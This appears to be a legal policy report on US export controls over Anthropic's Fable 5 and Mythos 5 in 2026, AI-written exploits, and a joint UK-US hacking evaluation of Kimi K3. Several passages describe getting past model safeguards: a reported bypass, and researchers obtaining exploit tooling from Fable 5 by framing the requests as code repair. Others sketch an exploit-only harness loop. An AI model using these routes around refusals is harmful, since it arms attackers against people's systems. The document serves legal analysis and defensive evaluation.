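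Two weeks of talks followed. On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. On June 30 he withdrew the license requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

In return, Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for model releases, and report malicious activity (Spencer Fane, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but he set no criteria for that decision.

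### The "is informed" letter and its two legal grounds

In an "is informed" letter, BIS privately tells a company that it needs a license for certain transactions, even if it did not need one before. The restriction takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular parties in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The restriction in the Anthropic letter applied to almost the whole world.

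One of the two grounds Lutnick cited was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute that authorizes the EAR. The provision lets Commerce establish interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Commerce had never applied it to a commercially available AI model, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

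Four House members, two from each party, questioned this ground in a June 18 letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the same section of the statute requires before the government identifies a technology for control.

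The other ground was 15 CFR 744.22, which restricts exports for "military-intelligence" uses and users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Paragraph (b) lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach such a user. This applies to any item subject to the EAR, whether or not it is on the control list.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for seeing a risk. But the firm knew of no precedent for using this rule to require a license for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose. Commerce could have answered that a Russian intelligence officer can pose as a customer in London, though that argument would be stronger for Fable 5, which was open to the public, than for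 Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

### Whether using a model is an export

Either ground still requires an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things that such an order might control: the model's weights, its outputs and access to the running model. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run it. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export law, but Anthropic's customers never receive them. Outputs may or may not qualify as controlled technology, but Lutnick's letter named the models rather than any particular output. The dispute was therefore mainly about access to the running model.

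The deemed-export rule applies to a foreign user inside the United States only if technology or source code is "released" to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that no release occurs, because the user sends a prompt, gets an answer and never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. The essay relies on a rule clarifying definitions, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release and that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing.

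Commerce would not need to show a release when the user is abroad, because sending or taking an item out of the country also counts as an export. But Anthropic sends that user only an answer, not the model named in the letter.

Mayer Brown also notes that the EAR define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and that Lutnick did not identify any item for which the two models were required. The definition mentions "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and cannot have referred to AI models of this kind.

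Anthropic might also have argued that Fable 5 was already published and so outside the EAR. Harvard Law Review calls this defense plausible because the model was widely available. It looks weaker than the argument about release, because hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5 but none could obtain a copy or pass one on.

### BIS's opinions on cloud computing

BIS had considered remote use of software three times before, in advisory opinions that answered questions from companies.

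In January 2009 BIS decided that providing computing capacity for customers to store data or run programs on someone else's computers is not subject to the EAR. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) concluded that the provider is generally not the exporter of controlled data that its customers place in the cloud. In January 2011 BIS added that a provider does not make a deemed export of that data by employing foreign staff to maintain its servers.

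The third opinion is closest to the Anthropic case. In November 2014 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2014) replied to a company whose online store let customers use full-featured programs in the cloud without downloading them. According to DeButts (2014), BIS answered that letting someone use export-controlled software only on the provider's servers does not export the software to that person. A customer who uses Fable 5 through a website seems to be in the same position. In its FAQ on hacking tools, BIS similarly said that a penetration tester who runs a tool from an American server is not exporting anything.

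Companies relied widely on the three opinions, which were still on BIS's website on June 30, 2026, according to Mayer Brown. But the opinions are not regulations, and BIS can reconsider them. Nixon Peabody warned in 2011 that the first opinion covered only a limited situation and that each case depends on its facts.

The opinions are also less helpful to Anthropic's staff than to its customers. Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud* explains that the 2011 opinion concerned customers' data. The deemed-export rule still applied if foreign staff gained access to other controlled software or technology. An engineer may be able to open the file containing a model's weights, which customers cannot do.

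### The distillation argument

Distillation could help Commerce show that access to a model amounts to a release. In distillation, a rival sends a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review expected Commerce to argue that a determined user can extract much of what the model can do. Anthropic itself had warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek were extracting its models' capabilities in this way.

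The essay replies by comparing models to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code, so showing someone object code is not a release, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay argues that using a model should likewise not count as a release just because distillation is possible.

The comparison is persuasive for users inside the United States but less persuasive for those abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an ordinary export. Distillation is also a real risk if laboratories have already done it. However, it takes a very large number of questions, so the argument supports action against customers who behave like distillers but does not explain why a British hospital that asks for help with a spreadsheet would receive the model's technology.

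### Why the letter did not rest on the intrusion-software entries

Lutnick did not cite 4D004 or 4E001.c, the entries for attack software and exploit know-how, and Commerce has not explained why. Both would have been awkward to use. 4D004 covers software "specially designed or modified" for attack tooling, while Fable 5 is a general-purpose model. License Exception ACE would also have let Anthropic provide a listed item to most of the world without applying for a license. The military-intelligence rule let Commerce require a license even for Britain, without having to classify the models.

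There was also no usable entry for AI models. The Biden administration had created one for model weights in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and does not enforce it. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could still publish a control in 0Y521, a holding category for items without their own entry. Developers would then at least know which technical thresholds concern the government.

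Sanctions law was another possible legal basis, since the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. Harvard Law Review describes it as even weaker, because the underlying statute bars controls on "informational materials", a term that arguably includes a model's answers.

### The government's account

Commerce gave no public reasons for the order in June. The fullest early defense of it came from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, whose account Rozenshtein reports. Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a bypass that made a "cyber weapon" operable. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the government turned to export controls as a last resort.

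Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, answered questions about the letter at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had contacted the White House. He said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, which, like BIS, is part of Commerce.

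Kessler also said that BIS had not put the letter through interagency review and did not have to. He explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications but do not have to approve "is informed" letters. His explanation answers the complaint about the military-intelligence rule better than it answers the House members' question, which was about a separate process under section 4817.

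His testimony also shows how officials might use the power again. On June 2 the president had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. Ami Bera, a Democrat from California, asked what would make the next company come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the executive order's process. A developer deciding whether to let CAISI test a model early can hardly see that choice as entirely voluntary.

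### The critics' account

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the bypass narrow and said officials had provided only verbal evidence of it. Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in statute.

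In an open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, on June 14, security professionals asked the government to lift the order and to assess AI risks openly and scientifically in future. The first 54 signatories included Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, and Joe Levy, chief executive of the security company Sophos, according to Poireault (2026), in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*. The number later passed 120, PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reports. The signatories conceded that the models were good at finding flaws and turning them into working attacks, but argued that attackers could still use other models, including Chinese ones, to do similar work, while defenders lost a useful tool.

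Most of the signatories had not seen Amazon's report, but Anthropic had privately shown it to Katie Moussouris, who had helped renegotiate the 2013 Wassenaar controls and now runs the security company Luta Security. In the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she describes researchers giving the models code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but repaired it. The researchers then used several manual steps to turn its work into scripts for testing the repairs.

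Moussouris argues that nobody can remove this ability without making the model worse at defense. To repair a flaw, a programmer has to find it, understand why it matters and check that the repair works, often by trying the attack again. She sees the same unintended harm to defenders as in the 2013 controls.

Moussouris's argument is strong on the technical point, and later events partly support it. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, so a developer can suppress the behavior. But the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which is the drawback she predicted. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the order was necessary on June 12, though Commerce may have had unpublished evidence.

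Some observers suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. The two actions rest on different laws, however. In September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision in one of two parallel cases (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*). The ruling did not settle whether Commerce could control access to the models.

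### Foreign testers and foreign staff

UK AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. As a foreign body, it then fell within the license requirement, whose main sentence made no exception for allied governments. It is unclear whether the institute lost access. Anthropic said it had suspended both models for all users, but did not mention the institute's later access in either of its statements on the order. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports more generally that the loss of the models "stunted" allies' cyber capabilities.

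The June 26 exemption probably did not help UK AISI either, because Anthropic described the organizations that regained Mythos 5 as American. On June 30 the company was still working with the US government to extend access to international Glasswing partners. After that date foreign testers no longer needed a license, but their access could still depend on an informal US government decision.

The order's reported wording covered the models but not what testers had already produced with them. If UK AISI held exploits or transcripts from its earlier work, the ordinary rules for each item still applied.

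The order covered Anthropic's foreign staff unless they were permanent residents, so an engineer with a green card could keep working while a colleague on a temporary work visa could not. Commerce's legal case was strongest for restricting staff who handle the model weights, since opening the weights is probably a release. But the order also barred foreign employees from merely using the models. Rozenshtein warned that the order could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

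The June 26 letter lifted the restriction on these employees for Mythos 5 but left it in place for Fable 5. For four days, a British engineer at Anthropic was formally allowed to work with Mythos 5 but not with Fable 5, the more protected version of the same model.

American testing firms with foreign staff faced the same difficulty. A firm on the June 26 list could let its British employees use Mythos 5 from that day, but a firm not on the list had to wait unless Anthropic obtained a license. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls that account for users' nationality.

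### The lawsuit, the bill and the chip guidance

No court has decided whether access to a model is an export. Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, was building Fable 5 into its legal software. It sued in Washington on June 23, arguing that the order "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest". According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, the company said that no control list classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance.

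Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published on July 31 by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. Another company that loses access to a model could still make the same arguments.

Congress had already started on a bill that would give BIS clearer authority. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to a foreign person's access to a controlled item over a network, including the internet. The House passed it in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. WTF Vote's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) lists a companion bill in the Senate Banking Committee. The legislation was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein treat the bill as a sign that Congress did not think BIS already had this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive,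 since legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

BIS had already dealt with remote access to computing power differently. Its May 2025 policy statement on chips used to train AI models warned that exporters may need a license for advanced chips if they know that a foreign data center will use them to train a model for a Chinese customer, and that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The license requirement applies to the chips but depends partly on how the remote customer will use them, so BIS can restrict some remote use without treating the use itself as an export. This method would not cover a foreign tester who sends prompts to a model on a server in Virginia, because neither the chips nor the weights leave the country.

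## When an AI model, test harness or answer is itself a controlled item

Commerce Secretary Lutnick restricted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 without classifying either model, so it is still unclear whether any AI system is on the control list as a hacking tool. The Wassenaar members wrote the intrusion software entries with products like FinFisher in mind. A model can now write an exploit, a harness can automate the steps, and the model's answer can explain the method. BIS has published no ruling on whether the entries cover the model, the harness or the answer, so exporters have to rely on the wording of the regulations, BIS's general guidance and lawyers' arguments.

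### The "specially designed" test

Entry 4D004 covers software "specially designed" or modified to generate, command and control, or deliver intrusion software. The Wassenaar list does not define "specially designed", but the American regulations do, in BIS's *Part 772*. That definition first includes a broad set of items and then excludes some of them.

Paragraph (a) can catch software in two ways. Under (a)(1), software is specially designed if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for achieving or exceeding the functions in the entry. Under (a)(2), software is specially designed if it is for use in or with a commodity (a physical article or material) on the control list or the US arms list.

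4D004 describes a function without mentioning a commodity that the software accompanies. For entries of that kind, BIS's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) tells exporters to use (a)(1), although BIS's *"Specially Designed" Decision Tool* treats (a)(2) as the usual route for software.

BIS illustrates "peculiarly responsible" with an entry for equipment that sets off explosives electrically. A garage door opener sends a signal that makes another device act, so someone could wire it to a charge, but it doesn't qualify as "peculiarly responsible" because its range is short and its encoding is simple. A transmitter with a long range, interference-resistant encoding and signals specific to blasting caps would qualify.

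Paragraph (b) then offers six releases, and software needs only one of them.

| Release | What frees the software |
|---|---|
| (b)(1) | An official ruling has already placed it outside the "specially designed" entries |
| (b)(2) | Nothing, since this release is for screws, washers and similar parts |
| (b)(3) | It matches software used with a product that is already in production and is unlisted or under only the lightest controls |
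| (b)(4) | Its developers knew it would serve both listed products and unlisted or lightly controlled ones |
| (b)(5) | They developed it for general purposes, with no particular product or type of product in mind |
| (b)(6) | They developed it for lightly controlled or unlisted products; BIS reserves this release for lightly controlled entries, which 4D004 is not |

An exporter who relies on (b)(4) or (b)(5) needs documents from the time of development, such as design papers, marketing plans or contracts. The software's first use and its main market are irrelevant.

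The "specially designed" test fits software poorly in places. Read literally, (b)(3) could exempt almost any hacking tool, because hacking tools run on ordinary computers that are in production and lightly controlled. BIS is unlikely to accept a reading that leaves 4D004 covering almost nothing, but its FAQ does not address the problem. 4D004 also covers software "modified" for the same functions, a term the definition does not explain. If a company retrains an existing model, the model might not count as "specially designed" but still be controlled as "modified" software.

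### A general model that can write exploits

General models such as GPT-6 Astra look least like 4D004 software, because their ability to produce exploits comes largely from the same training that lets them repair programs and explain code. Compilers, which turn source code into running programs, also help to produce exploits, but people don't generally regard them as attack tools.

Release (b)(5) probably helps a general model as well, because it depends on which products the developer meant the software to work with, and a general model is not meant for any particular one. This is probably true even though "knowledge" in the US regulations includes awareness of a high probability, and the developers of the strongest models know from their own tests that the models can write exploits.

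The garage door opener precedent offers limited reassurance, because BIS excused the opener partly on the ground that it would make a poor detonator, and the best models are excellent at writing exploits. BIS also notes that different products may share properties that meet the test. If a developer had trained a general model heavily on exploit tasks, BIS could point to that training as the responsible property. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI suggests looking for such evidence in the training data, since selecting and labeling data for a purpose shows what the developer wanted.

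There is also some doubt whether a model is software. BIS marks software entries with a D and technology entries with an E, and it numbered its January 2025 control on model weights 4E091. If weights are technology, 4D004 cannot cover the file alone, though it might cover the file together with the program that runs it. Entry 4E001.c would then be the alternative, but weights are an unusual kind of know-how because nobody can read an exploit method from them. Brockmann thinks a model could count as either, depending on the case.

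Mayer Brown (2026) warned that if BIS now treats models themselves as controlled technology, the precedent could reach far beyond one or two developers.

### GPT-5.6-Cyber

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, the company's "latest cybersecurity-specific model". OpenAI offers it to approved defenders through a program called Daybreak. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes the model as a more permissive version of the general model GPT-5.6 Sol.

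In an internal OpenAI test, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 percent of advanced hacking requests and the standard model completed 1.5 percent, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model*. *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber, Its Most Permissive Cybersecurity Model Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the requests included developing exploit chains, which are sequences of exploits that together take over a system.

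These facts make it a serious possibility that 4D004 applies. OpenAI adapted an existing model in a way that changed how it handles requests for exploits. The company's description of the model would also make it difficult to claim that it is exempt from control as general-purpose software.

OpenAI could answer that the test measures willingness more than skill. In an example OpenAI published, the default version of an earlier model, GPT-5.5, declined to write a proof of concept for a known flaw, although the company allows approved users to give the same model that task. GPT-5.5 also wrote many working exploits in ExploitGym with its filters off. On this view, OpenAI removed restrictions from a general model rather than building an attack tool. The argument has some force under the "peculiarly responsible" test but less against the word "modified", since a model that refuses nearly every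 such request is of little use for generating exploits.

A better defense is that the model does many other things, such as finding flaws and checking repairs. BIS does not control scanners that find flaws without exploiting them. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model's successor, released on November 5, as "trained to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities". That model also develops fixes, but validating a flaw often means exploiting it. As with penetration-testing tools, customers' permission to test their targets does not change the classification.

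Whether the model falls under 4D004 has little practical effect for now, because customers use it on OpenAI's servers and never receive a copy. It would matter if OpenAI installed the model in a foreign partner's data center. Even if the model were controlled under 4D004, License Exception ACE would normally cover an installation for UK AISI in London.

### A harness built only to produce exploits

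A harness would have no use other than developing exploits if it gave a model a known flaw and a debugger, instructed it to defeat each of the target's protections in turn, ran every attempt, returned the errors and stopped when an exploit worked. OpenAI's Codex harness, by contrast, connects models to code, tools, tests and human review for both ordinary programming and OpenAI's security work.

Of the three, the exploit-only harness looks most like 4D004 software. Its developers built its loop, prompts and feedback specifically to generate exploits, and their design papers would probably show this.

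The main counterargument is that the model, not the harness, writes the exploit, and the harness cannot work without a model. BIS could reply that the two form a "system", which the regulations define as any combination of items, including software, that "operate together to perform a function". Entry 4A005 covers systems and equipment specially designed to generate intrusion software. A general model and a specialized harness could therefore form a controlled system even if the model alone is unlisted.

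Testers who argue that they built the harness to measure models also have a weak case, because control depends on the software's properties and the list has no exemption for measurement. They have a stronger case if the harness works only on targets whose defenses are switched off, because the resulting exploits may not be intrusion software.

An institute can reduce the risk by sending parts separately. A checker that looks for a particular number in memory generates nothing, so it is probably not on the control list if it is sent without the prompts and the loop. Publishing the whole harness, as Cheng and colleagues did, takes it outside the US regulations altogether.

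An exporter who wants certainty can ask BIS for a ruling. Even if the software meets the test and none of the releases applies, BIS can rule that it is not "specially designed", but only if the Commerce, Defense and State departments all agree. The ruling would not bind other governments. Brockmann notes that states differ in how strictly they interpret "specially designed or modified", so a British official could require a license for a harness despite such a ruling.

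### Answers as exploit know-how

A model's answer can raise an export control problem even if the model itself is not on a control list. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that export controls depend on what information does, regardless of who or what produced it. A missile schematic is as dangerous in a chatbot's answer as in a leaked document. The US definition of technology does not mention an author.

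The article's examples come from weapons, radar and other advanced technology, but its reasoning also applies to hacking. If a person's unpublished account of how to turn a browser crash into control of the machine falls under 4E001.c, the same account from a model should too. Oddly, when a model supplies both an exploit and an explanation, the explanation is more likely to need authorization, because BIS treats the machine-executable exploit as unlisted.

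The Law Reform Institute tested whether AI models can already produce controlled information. It worked with an expert who had previously analyzed for the State Department whether items fall under the ITAR arms rules. The institute put straightforward questions to publicly available models from four leading American developers, without trying to get around safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as ITAR technical data in at least one category of arms.

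The paper acknowledges that this was a proof of concept, not a full benchmark, and that nobody built the items to check whether the information was accurate. It also withholds the categories to avoid giving readers a guide, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests. The finding rests on an expert's judgment rather than an official ruling, and it concerns arms, not exploit know-how. For exploits, the benchmarks are better evidence because a checker confirmed that the code worked.

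According to Just Security, neither BIS nor the State Department office that runs the ITAR has issued authoritative guidance on AI outputs.

### Who exports an answer

The regulations define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control the sending of items out of the United States". If a user in Shanghai asks an American model how to exploit a flaw, the user is the recipient. Just Security therefore considers the company that developed the model and gave the user access to be the most defensible choice of exporter, at least when one company does both. That company decides who gets access and which safeguards to install. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so a company may be liable even if a user tricked the model.

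The company could object that it never chose to send the information, since the user wrote the prompt and no employee read the reply. It could also cite BIS's 2009 opinion on cloud computing, but that opinion concerned customers who supplied their own data, whereas the AI company's model creates the answer. Just Security's argument is more persuasive, though Harvard Law Review treats as unsettled whether the provider exports anything when a foreign user receives a reply.

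If a testing firm in Virginia obtains an exploit write-up from a model and emails it to London, the firm is the exporter, regardless of who owns the model.

License Exception ACE would cover exploit know-how that a company's model sends to most foreign users, unless the company has reason to know of a planned break-in. Users whom ACE excludes, such as most private parties in China, are harder to handle because they can hide their location. A model also cannot reliably determine during a conversation whether its answer is controlled. Just Security says developers cannot make these judgments in real time or block every sensitive subject without severely damaging the product's usefulness, and that they risk violations if they ignore the rules. It recommends that the government set stricter expectations for the most dangerous technologies and more flexible ones for the rest.

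### When an answer counts as published

Much of what a model writes repeats public material, which the US regulations do not cover. They should therefore not restrict where someone can send an answer that summarizes a public exploit write-up.

Just Security gives reasons why other answers may not count as published. A model can combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published. An explanation of the undocumented technique that Mythos Preview used in ExploitBench, for example, would have been new. The ITAR also recognizes only certain channels of publication, so information can count as published under BIS's rules and still be controlled under the ITAR.

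The last reason is the most important for public chatbots. Published information is available to everyone, but a reply to one prompt goes to one person. A developer could argue that anyone may ask the same model the same question. That argument has some appeal for short factual answers, but it is much weaker for an exploit that took a model hours of trial and error, because another user may not get the same result. BIS has not ruled on either kind of answer.

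### Exploits written abroad with an American model

Suppose a tester in London obtains an exploit and an explanation from GPT-6 Astra. If the model ran on a server in Virginia, the answer was generated in the United States and then sent abroad, so it was probably an American export and is probably of American origin. Sending it on to a contractor in Japan would then be a reexport. The tester could argue that British prompts and a British harness were responsible for much of the result, and no published rule covers how to divide origin between a user and a model.

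If the same model ran on a server in London, the answer would never have been in the United States, and BIS would need another basis for jurisdiction. The US regulations cover foreign-made items that contain more than a set share of controlled American content, and some that are the "direct product" of American software or technology in specified entries on the control list.

Neither rule fits AI-written exploits well. An exploit does not contain the model's weights, and an unlisted model is not in any of the specified entries. Using an American compiler does not make a British engineer's program American, which suggests that using an American model in London does not make an exploit American. But if BIS listed the model, the direct-product rules could apply to some of its output. No official ruling applies any of these rules to AI-written exploits.

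### Open weights

Anyone can download, run and change an open-weight model. Weights that anyone may take and pass on easily fit the US exclusion for published material. Even a model trained only to write exploits would probably no longer be subject to the regulations once its maker published the weights without restrictions on sharing them. The January 2025 control on model weights also excluded open-weight models, as the law firm King & Spalding noted.

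The exclusion covers the published file but not everything that people make with it. If an institute downloads an open model, retrains it to write exploits and doesn't publish the new version, that version could fall under 4D004 for the same reasons as GPT-5.6-Cyber. Unpublished answers from an open model can also be exploit know-how. The exporter would then be whoever sends them abroad, since the model's maker takes no part in the transfer.

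Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". Under the existing rules, the government can restrict weights before publication, when they are as secret as those of any closed model. It can also control the chips needed to train and run large models, and require licenses for private versions of models and unpublished exploit know-how.

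Stopping a developer from publishing would be the most effective of these measures and the most open to challenge. BIS could send the developer a letter like the one it sent to Anthropic, but the developer might invoke the First Amendment. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building speech protections into any licensing system either way.

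American controls on publication would also miss most of the leading open models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that the most capable ones are largely Chinese, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. It cites UK AISI's July estimate that leading open models trail the best closed ones in hacking ability by only four to seven months. US regulations let BIS relax a control when comparable items are available abroad, but BIS decides this item by item. That approach suits a machine part better than a model that can answer questions in many controlled fields.

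American export rules still apply when an American uses a Chinese model. If a tester in Virginia runs Kimi K3 and saves an unpublished explanation of how the model's exploit works, the explanation is subject to American law because it is in the United States. Emailing it to Shanghai is an export.

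## The British-American test of Kimi K3, item by item

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested how well Kimi K3 could hack in July 2026. Moonshot AI of Beijing had released the model on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27, after which anyone could run it. In a preliminary assessment dated July 23, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it far behind the strongest American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking.

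The assessment reports scores and methods but does not list the files that the institutes sent each other, so the public cannot tell whether any exploit or transcript was sent between Britain and the United States. But British and American rules are clear enough to work out what the institutes could lawfully have exchanged.

### The two tests

The 41 V8 flaws in ExploitBench all date from 2024 or later, and Google had already patched them. A model can earn credit for 16 separate capabilities, according to TechInformed. They range from reaching the faulty code to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any instructions on the target.

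Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models averaged 76 percent. The difference was greatest for arbitrary code execution, the top of the scale, which Kimi K3 achieved on none of the 41 tasks and the strongest models achieved on an average of 20.

The other test was "The Last Ones", UK AISI's simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected database. This takes 32 steps, which include breaking into web applications, stealing credentials, reverse engineering, and compromising the system that builds the company's software. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them all.

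Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack in 1 of 10 attempts, whereas the two best models in earlier tests had finished it in 6 and 7. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1 percent to about 45 percent, so the test shows that Kimi K3 can complete the attack but not how reliably. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, and it contained a path built for the attacker.

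The institutes could run only some of their usual tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it. Their overall estimate of its hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone and is less certain than their estimates for other models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits. The institutes tested the American models with system-level safeguards switched off to measure those models' maximum ability.

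Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution in ExploitBench, so any exploits of that kind in the comparison came from American models without their usual safeguards. Kimi K3's most sensitive record is probably the transcript of its one complete attack on the simulated network.

### What the institutes have agreed about sharing

The institutes cooperate under a memorandum of understanding that the two governments signed on April 1, 2024, when both were still called AI Safety Institutes. According to the UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intend to develop a shared approach to testing, including methods and infrastructure, carry out at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model, and explore staff exchanges.

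UK AISI's announcement of the agreement also mentioned sharing access to models. The U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement, *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, emphasized sharing information and exchanging experts. In late 2024, the institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

The British summary's only statement about sensitive material is that the institutes will share information "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". It doesn't mention secrecy levels, limits on passing material to other agencies, or a procedure for handling a dangerous discovery. The memorandum therefore seems to give neither institute any permission it doesn't already have under export law.

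The reference to contracts could matter more in practice. An institute needs a developer's cooperation to test a closed model without its safeguards, and the developer may insist on a contract that limits who can see the results. That limit could block a transfer that both governments' export rules allow.

### Why American exporters no longer need ACE for Britain

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created License Exception ACE in 2021, American exporters needed it or some other authorization to send attack tools and exploit know-how to Britain. On April 19, 2024, BIS's *Export Control Revisions for Australia, United Kingdom, United States (AUKUS) Enhanced Trilateral* (2024) removed several license requirements for Australia and Britain to support the AUKUS partnership. One was "national security column 1", the main reason for control in the hacking entries.

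An American exporter needs neither a license nor an exception to send attack software or exploit know-how to Britain, unless some other rule applies. The current eCFR text controls 4D004 and 4E001.c for national security (column 1) and anti-terrorism (column 1). Akin Gump's *New Controls on Cybersecurity Items* (2022) gives the same two reasons for 4A005. The Country Chart, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 738*, has no "X" for the United Kingdom in either column. The country's only remaining "X" is for chemical and biological weapons.

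BIS did not mention intrusion software when it made this change. It was mainly concerned with military items, for which it had been issuing more than 1,800 licenses a year to the two countries. But the Country Chart is part of the regulations, so this conclusion has a firmer legal basis than one that depends on the FAQ. If BIS restored the requirement, UK AISI would still qualify for ACE because it belongs to a government outside Group D.

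Encryption is the main complication. BIS kept its encryption controls for Britain, although Canada is exempt from them (Nixon Peabody, *BIS loosens US export controls for Australia and UK*, 2024). An attack tool with controlled encryption features therefore still needs License Exception ENC or a license. A server with advanced AI chips may also come under worldwide chip controls, whatever software it carries. BIS can still require a license because of a particular user or use, or by sending a letter like the one Anthropic received.

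### The six items in both directions

The table assumes that the two institutes are sharing unpublished material with each other and will use it only on their own test systems. "Open license" means Britain's open general license for dual-use items. UK AISI would have to register for it because the Crown exemption does not cover such items.

| Item | Likely entry | United States to Britain | Britain to United States | Confidence |
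|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw report | None, if it does not explain how to exploit the flaw | No license | No license | High |
| Working exploit | None, according to BIS | No license | Probably none; the open license is a safeguard | High for American law, lower for British |
| Transcript | 4E001.c if it teaches the method | No license; ACE is a fallback | Open license | Moderate on the entry, high on the result |
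| Test harness | None if general; possibly 4D004 if built only to produce exploits | No license, but ENC if it has controlled encryption | Open license if listed | Moderate on the entry, fairly high on the result |
| Cyber range | Probably none for the target machines; possibly 4D004 for attack tools supplied with them | As for the harness | Open license for any listed part | Moderate |
| Scores | None | No license | No license | Very high |

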